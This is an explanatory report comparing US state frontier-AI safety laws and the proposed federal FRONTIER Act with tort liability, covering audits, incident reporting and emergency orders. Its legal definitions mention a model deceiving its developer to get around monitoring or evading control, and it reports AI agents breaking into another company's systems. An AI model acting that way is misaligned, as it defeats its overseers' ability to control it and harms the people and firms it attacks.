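# US Proposals to Regulate Powerful AI, Compared with Liability for the Harm It Causes

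## How law can act before harm and after it

US lawmakers can limit the damage from a dangerous technology in two ways. They can require its makers to take precautions and give officials the power to check, or they can let injured people collect money from the makers afterwards. American law does both for cars, drugs and aircraft. But legislators have so far relied almost entirely on precautions for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Three states have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and a growing number of bills in Congress would go further. Fewer proposals would make developers pay for the harm their models cause.

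### Inspections and lawsuits

The law can act both before and after a new apartment block causes harm. Before anyone moves in, the city reviews the plans against a building code, sends an inspector to look at the foundations, and can stop the work if the builder hasn't followed the code, even if nobody has been hurt. If a balcony collapses three years later, the injured tenants can sue the builder, and a court decides whether the builder must pay and how much.

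The city's work is an example of regulation before harm, in which a public authority enforces duties that a company must meet whether or not anyone is harmed. The tenants' suit is an example of liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. "Before" and "after" refer here to what triggers the law. Liability can also prevent harm, since a builder who fears a lawsuit may buy stronger bolts. Incident reporting counts as regulation even though a company reports only after something has gone wrong, because the company owes the report to a public office and victims receive nothing from it.

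Regulating before harm takes more foresight than imposing liability after it. A building inspector has to know beforehand which defects make balconies collapse. Building codes draw on long experience of such collapses, but there is hardly any comparable experience with AI yet. A court can examine the wreckage, but it can do nothing until someone who can prove an injury sues a defendant who still has money.

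### What an injured person has to prove

Most lawsuits over injuries fall under tort law, which also covers other losses and is mostly state law made by judges. Under its ordinary standard, negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The tenants might show, for instance, that a competent builder would have anchored the balcony differently.

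Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few activities they regard as abnormally dangerous. A demolition firm whose blast cracks the house next door pays for the repair even if its crew took every precaution.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The defect may be in how one item was made, in the design of all of them, or in a missing warning. In many states, a claim about design depends on whether a reasonable alternative was available, which brings it close to negligence, even though lawyers often call product liability strict.

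A court normally sets damages equal to the victim's loss. It can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but generally only for conduct worse than carelessness, such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger.

A private right of action is a provision that lets individuals, and not only officials, sue over a breach of a statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly creates none and leaves enforcement to public officials. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, only California's attorney general may sue for the penalties that the statute sets for developers. Both statutes preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so a person injured by a frontier model can still bring a negligence claim, but cannot sue a developer merely for failing to publish its safety plan.

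### Who makes which rules

Congress writes statutes for the whole country and usually leaves the detail to federal agencies, which publish draft regulations and take comments before issuing final ones. The main federal bill on frontier AI, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026, follows this pattern. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests advanced models. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists it under a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

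State legislatures write statutes for their own states and can also leave the details to agencies, as New York has done with its Department of Financial Services. State courts make most tort law. Each state's judges decide one dispute at a time and later judges follow their reasoning, so the rule on a given kind of injury can differ between Ohio and Texas. A state legislature can change the rules its courts have made, for example by capping damages. Federal courts apply state tort law when they hear injury suits between citizens of different states. Congress could create a federal right to sue, but it has not done so for most injuries.

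Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The choice matters for AI because the states acted first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has a narrower clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which would ordinarily include tort law.

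### Which models and which disasters the laws cover

These texts identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, not by what the models can do. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without a break would need a little under four months.

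A threshold based on computing power is easier to administer than one based on capability, because a company can estimate computing power before training begins. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, and to favor ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could in time fall below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation, but does not give the Under Secretary power to lower it.

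Bigger companies have heavier duties, though the state laws and the federal bill differ on this point. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same revenue test as the California and New York laws.

| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
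| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same |

Because of the spending test, a young company that had raised billions from investors but sold little could count as large under the federal bill once its revenue passed $50 million, even though it would escape the heavier state duties.

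The figures in the last row come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which also limits how the disaster comes about. In the state laws, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
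- evade the control of its developer or user.

The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the first item and covers any help that is not publicly available, even if it is below expert level. All four texts exclude the lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could readily find elsewhere. They also exclude a fall in share prices from property damage.

This definition excludes much of the harm AI can cause. A chatbot that encourages one user's suicide falls far below the threshold. A model that cheated two million people of $1,000 each would also be excluded, unless a court treated the whole scheme as one incident. The safety plans that these laws require need not cover such cases, and a lawsuit is the main route to compensation for the people harmed.

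### The position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. California's law, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first in the nation on frontier AI safety, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to meet the duties on safety plans and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers deploy their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Members of Congress proposed a series of bills in 2026, particularly after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face that summer, but Congress has enacted none of the frontier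 safety bills. Control of both chambers passes from Republicans to Democrats on January 3, 2027.

The size of the Democratic victory on November 3 changes which bills can pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so even if Democrats all vote together, they need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 House Republicans. Just before the election, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but he added that the two sides would probably make deals (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, and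 their sponsors must reintroduce them.

Observers read these numbers differently. The journalist Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, and thinks even strict liability for developers may come up for debate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more doubtful. It cites the veto, disagreement among Democrats over licensing and liability, and the approaching 2028 campaign, and concludes that Congress may not pass comprehensive legislation unless a major AI incident occurs. The votes of four Republican senators look attainable, but the eleven needed to override a veto do not, at least for now, so Hashim's forecast depends mostly on whether Trump would sign. Hashim thinks the defeat makes his signature more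 likely but not certain.

It is also unclear what voters asked for. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about catastrophes and how many about electricity bills. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

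Some effects do not depend on the president. Democrats will control committee hearings and subpoenas. According to the National Law Review, their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Broad preemption of state laws has become much less likely. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte. Democrats also won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

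The current proposals fall into five main positions, which overlap. Trahan, for example, has proposed both an audit bill and a liability bill.

- Supporters of state duties want developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to state officials, as California, New York and Illinois now require or soon will.
- Supporters of a national audit system, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) among them, want one federal standard in place of a patchwork, with independent auditors to check the largest developers.
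- Others want the power to halt dangerous models, and their plans, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* surveys, range from a mandatory shutdown mechanism to a permanent ban on superintelligence.
- Advocates of few rules, whom Gage calls the Tech Right, argue that regulation entrenches the leading companies and helps China, and want one federal law to preempt the states.
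- Advocates of liability want developers to pay when their systems cause harm, and Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue them in cases where an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person to do.

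## What California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers

Legislators took most of the wording of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 from California's SB 53, so the three laws differ mainly in deadlines, fines and audits.

### The duties all three states impose

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the laws excuse a reasonable statement made in good faith.

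A large frontier developer (revenue above $500 million) must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, and the other two states use the same list. The company must explain how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model). The framework must also cover the danger from models the company uses only internally, and the company must send state officials a summary of its assessments of that danger, normally every three months. Those summaries are not public, but the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments for each model it releases, as part of the transparency report.

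Under all three statutes, the company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards and must then follow them. None of the statutes sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will test the safeguards of any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company releases such a model after only one team has tested them, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If the framework had promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the attorney general would have little basis to sue.

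A company can also change the commitments in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the text means a developer could relax a commitment, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of these events:

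- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

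Except when a model deceives its developer, the developer has to report an incident only after somebody has suffered harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. The developer also would not have to report that its AI agent had broken into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, if the break-in injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion in damage and involved no deception of the developer. Officials will therefore hear little about near misses, which regulators in aviation and other fields use to learn of a danger before it kills people.

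California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but each state will publish anonymized information about them once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

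### Where the laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
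| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

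New York's law has the most room to change without a new vote. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, lets the new office write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting duties, such as making companies send it their frameworks. The law also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, which is slightly firmer than California's requirement to describe how the company "approaches" it. The firmer wording will help the office if it ever challenges a vague framework.

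### Illinois's annual audits

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer must also provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies.

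The auditor's signed report states whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The audit does not directly cover the rules on incident reporting, which are in a separate part of the act.

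The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework would prevent a catastrophe, so if a developer writes a weak framework and follows it fully, the auditor should still find that it complied.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the audit provisions well designed but doubts that they will work. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules that would prevent this. Bullock argues that only the uncertain prospect of a tort suit would then discourage a company from hiring an auditor who approves everything, so the regulation depends on liability to work. No Illinois audit has happened yet, so this is a prediction. The ban on payment by result does not solve the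 problem, because a disappointed client can hire another auditor the next year. Publication may help more, because a lead auditor who signs a careless report could lose their good reputation if the developer's failures later come out.

An earlier draft of California's law would have required audits too, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not require them.

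### Stopping a release, and suing over one

None of the three statutes lets officials stop a release because a model looks dangerous. New York and Illinois appear to come closest, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement described in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with no information about the model. A company that has filed it and paid its share of the office's costs may release any model. One that has not filed faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, the same as in Illinois.

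Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the main fines in each state apply only to large frontier developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue concealed a fatal loss of control, it would break the law in all three states, but no attorney general could collect the $1 million fine.

Like California and New York, Illinois gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of these duties but preserves their claims under existing law, such as negligence and product liability. California's SB 53 gives a right to sue only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and can recover their legal fees if they win.

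The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) provides that a large developer may still argue that another person or factor caused the harm. Defendants in tort cases can already argue this, so the clause creates no new defense and seems to guard against a misreading of the act.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Sen. Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. That year, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted catastrophic harm from models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

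The final version of SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep a model from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

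Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages, including punitive damages, and for an order to stop the conduct. Like its successor, the bill gave victims no right of their own to sue.

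Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He called for evidence-based rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

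Newsom then convened experts to work out a policy for frontier models, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 drew on their recommendations, and the state Senate passed an early version 37–0. Newsom signed the final bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 does little to meet the main objection in the veto of SB 1047. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, with an added revenue test for the heavier duties, and it gives no more weight than SB 1047 did to where a model is used. An annual review of its definitions makes it somewhat more adaptable. The duties changed more, since SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of care, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its damages.

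A company could publish a thorough framework, keep every promise in it, and still have its model help a terrorist kill 100 people. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the safeguards were unreasonable and sought damages. Under SB 53, the company would have committed no violation, and the victims' families would have only ordinary tort law. The legislature kept some of SB 1047's reasoning in SB 53's findings, where it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create an enforceable duty.

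New York also scaled back its bill. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act into line with California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

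### A minimum that states can raise

Supporters defend these laws as a start. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said at the signing of SB 315 that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Rep. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it in the Daily Herald to the safeguards governments created for cars, electricity and air travel.

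There is a good practical argument for this approach. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislature found that not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail. A law that makes the promises binding puts little burden on a careful company and makes it harder for any company to quietly drop its plan when a rival pulls ahead. An attorney general also has to decide only whether the company did what it said it would do, not how dangerous a frontier model is, which few states could judge. California had such a law in force 15 months after the veto.

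The minimum has risen since then. New York set a reporting deadline of three days, compared with California's 15, and Illinois added audits about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Bullock found that a federal discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. But the cuts to the RAISE Act suggest that a governor who wants to match California can also weaken a stronger bill to California's level.

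Critics object first that companies write their own standards. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in little detail. California has no realistic way to demand more. On this point the critics are right about the current law, since a company can make its framework easier to follow by promising less. Bullock still favors light regulation, but would add a federal agency with power to set a minimum quality for frameworks. New York's office might use its rulemaking power to do the same, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can police California software companies very rigorously.

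Officials may also have trouble discovering a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this problem. Because the big developers use one framework for the whole country, a breach that an Illinois auditor finds in 2028 could also give California's attorney general a case.

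The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes and $3 million in less than three hours. If following the framework meant delaying a major release by a month, the delay would cost far more than the fine. However, the caps apply to each violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws, unlike the federal discussion draft, do not clearly limit the total for a continuing breach to $1 million a day. An attorney general who could prove dozens of separate violations might therefore win a larger sum. A public finding that a company broke its own safety plan could also lose it customers. Even so, the fines alone are unlikely to change a decision with billions of dollars at stake.

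So far, a developer can meet most of the three laws' requirements by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring one auditor. The remaining burden is mostly duplicate paperwork, such as separate incident reports and two disclosure statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, and differences between state rules are a main reason some in Congress want to override these laws, but the overlap makes that complaint weaker for now. California and New York can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own act if that regime also required comparable audits. California and Illinois also stop their cities from adding rules. The differences would become a serious burden if a fourth state wrote different definitions,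 or if New York's office began to require reports that the other states do not.

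## Audits, incident reports and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the Commerce Department two powers that no state has. It could license outside organizations to judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards are good enough, and it could order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a dangerous model. In return, states could no longer write their own rules on several of the same subjects.

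### The draft behind the bill

Obernolte and Trahan first released a much larger text, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in early June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, as a reason to support the bill.

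The draft offered states and safety advocates a trade. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and in exchange federal officials would have taken over the states' work on frontier safety, with CAISI in charge. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts CAISI's authorized budget under the draft at $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the preemption, as did most of the opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

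The sponsors introduced a shorter bill on July 23. Its nine sections all cover frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six sponsors who backed the draft, three Republicans and three Democrats. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, replaces CAISI as the main regulator. The bill authorizes no budget for this office, although fees from large developers would cover the cost of registering them.

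### What each tier of developer would owe

The duties accumulate, so a very large developer must meet all three sets.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Published safety framework; compliance audit every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months; registration |
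| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The rules on incidents would close the biggest gap in the state laws. Under the U.S. House text, a developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights, the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer whose agent broke into another company's systems could argue that it never lost control because it was able to shut the agent down.

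Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a 100-day violation could cost $100 million. The fines would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to face the main state fines. The U.S. attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in to receive the reports could sue to collect the fines.

In other respects the bill is no stronger than the state laws. It bars developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in a transparency report, whereas the state laws cover false statements about catastrophic risk more generally. Its yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois.

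The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could stop a company from satisfying the law with a vague framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these minimums as binding on large developers. But the bill's fines apply to violations of section 4, which lists what a framework must contain without mentioning the Under Secretary's regulations. A court might well read section 4 together with the section on minimum requirements, but a developer facing a fine could argue that it had broken no duty in section 4.

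### How an IVO would assess a developer

Unlike a compliance auditor, an IVO would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, but only very large developers would need one.

An organization that wanted a license would submit a plan describing the tests it would use, how it would prescribe and check fixes, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. A licensed IVO would then have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

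1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have a finding softened before the government reads it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

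If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix. This addresses Bullock's worry that auditors in Illinois may compete to please the companies that pay them. But it works only if somebody discovers the failure, and a weak safeguard can go unnoticed for years because catastrophes are rare. The bill itself prohibits paying compliance auditors according to their findings, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to regulation.

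A more serious weakness is that the bill does not plainly require a developer to make the fixes. The developer can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its report. But suppose an IVO finds that a model's protections against misuse in biology are too weak, and the developer replies on time that it plans to do very little. The IVO calls the plan inadequate, and the developer publishes the report. The developer seems to have met its duties, and the model can stay on the market unless the danger is imminent.

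Bullock made the same objection to the June draft and noted that Trahan's office seemed willing to address it. The introduced bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which may help. But Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, and preferred a clear penalty in the statute.

Supporters think private assessors will keep pace with the technology better than officials could. Trahan's office argued that IVOs are inherently more agile than a federal regulator, and Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, expects the bill to create a competitive market of verifiers. That market will take time to develop, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire an IVO. Even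 if the government issued that license the day the rules were due, developers could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire an IVO. The bill would also make IVOs largely immune from lawsuits.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

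Read literally, this is a comparison of expected values. Let B be the expected benefits of a model. If possible catastrophes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and would cause losses L₁, L₂ and so on, the safeguards are acceptable when

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe to consider is a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $100 billion. Under the formula, the model passes as long as the chance of an attack is below 20%. It would therefore pass even with a one-in-six chance of 10,000 deaths, a risk most people would reject.

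The formula becomes very strict and almost impossible to apply when the possible loss is enormous. For a pandemic that killed 100 million people, the same assumptions give a loss of $1,000 trillion, and the model passes only if the chance of it happening is below 1 in 50,000. The model would fail at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and pass at 1 in a million, but an assessor would probably struggle to tell those two figures apart for an event that has never happened.

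The bill also favors approval by weighing all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic risks. A model's contribution to thousands of small frauds, for example, would not count against it. The bill does not say whether to count only the benefits that a safer rival model could not provide. It also does not require an assessment of whether another safeguard would be worth its cost. A developer could leave out a $5 million filter that would halve the risk of an attack and still pass if the model's total benefits were large enough. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff would focus on the developer's failure to include that filter.

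An IVO would probably replace this calculation with limits it could test. It might require that a model give a novice no significant help with a pathogen beyond what is available online, or that its safeguards survive a set number of hours of attack by experts. It could then treat the remaining risk as small enough for ordinary benefits to outweigh. The bill allows this because each IVO proposes its own benchmarks, which the Under Secretary must approve. The approved plans would then contain the real safety standard. Two IVOs could set different limits, and a developer could choose the more lenient IVO.

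### How the government could stop a model

The power to issue emergency orders belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. An order can cover a model's development, its release or its use inside the company, and can apply to all of these or only to particular users or purposes. The process has several steps:

1. **Referral.** An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
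2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer and lapses after 45 days at most.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
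4. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.
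6. **Penalties.** Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation is a crime, with up to 10 years in prison.

The deadlines are tight for the government too. If a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot simply issue another provisional order on the same facts.

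An order also covers modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by retraining the model under a new name. But if the developer has already published the weights, copies that other people have downloaded cannot be retrieved through an order.

Developers have reason to worry about provisional orders, because courts can hear only constitutional claims against them until a final order follows. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, and a judge might never do so if the Secretary let the order lapse.

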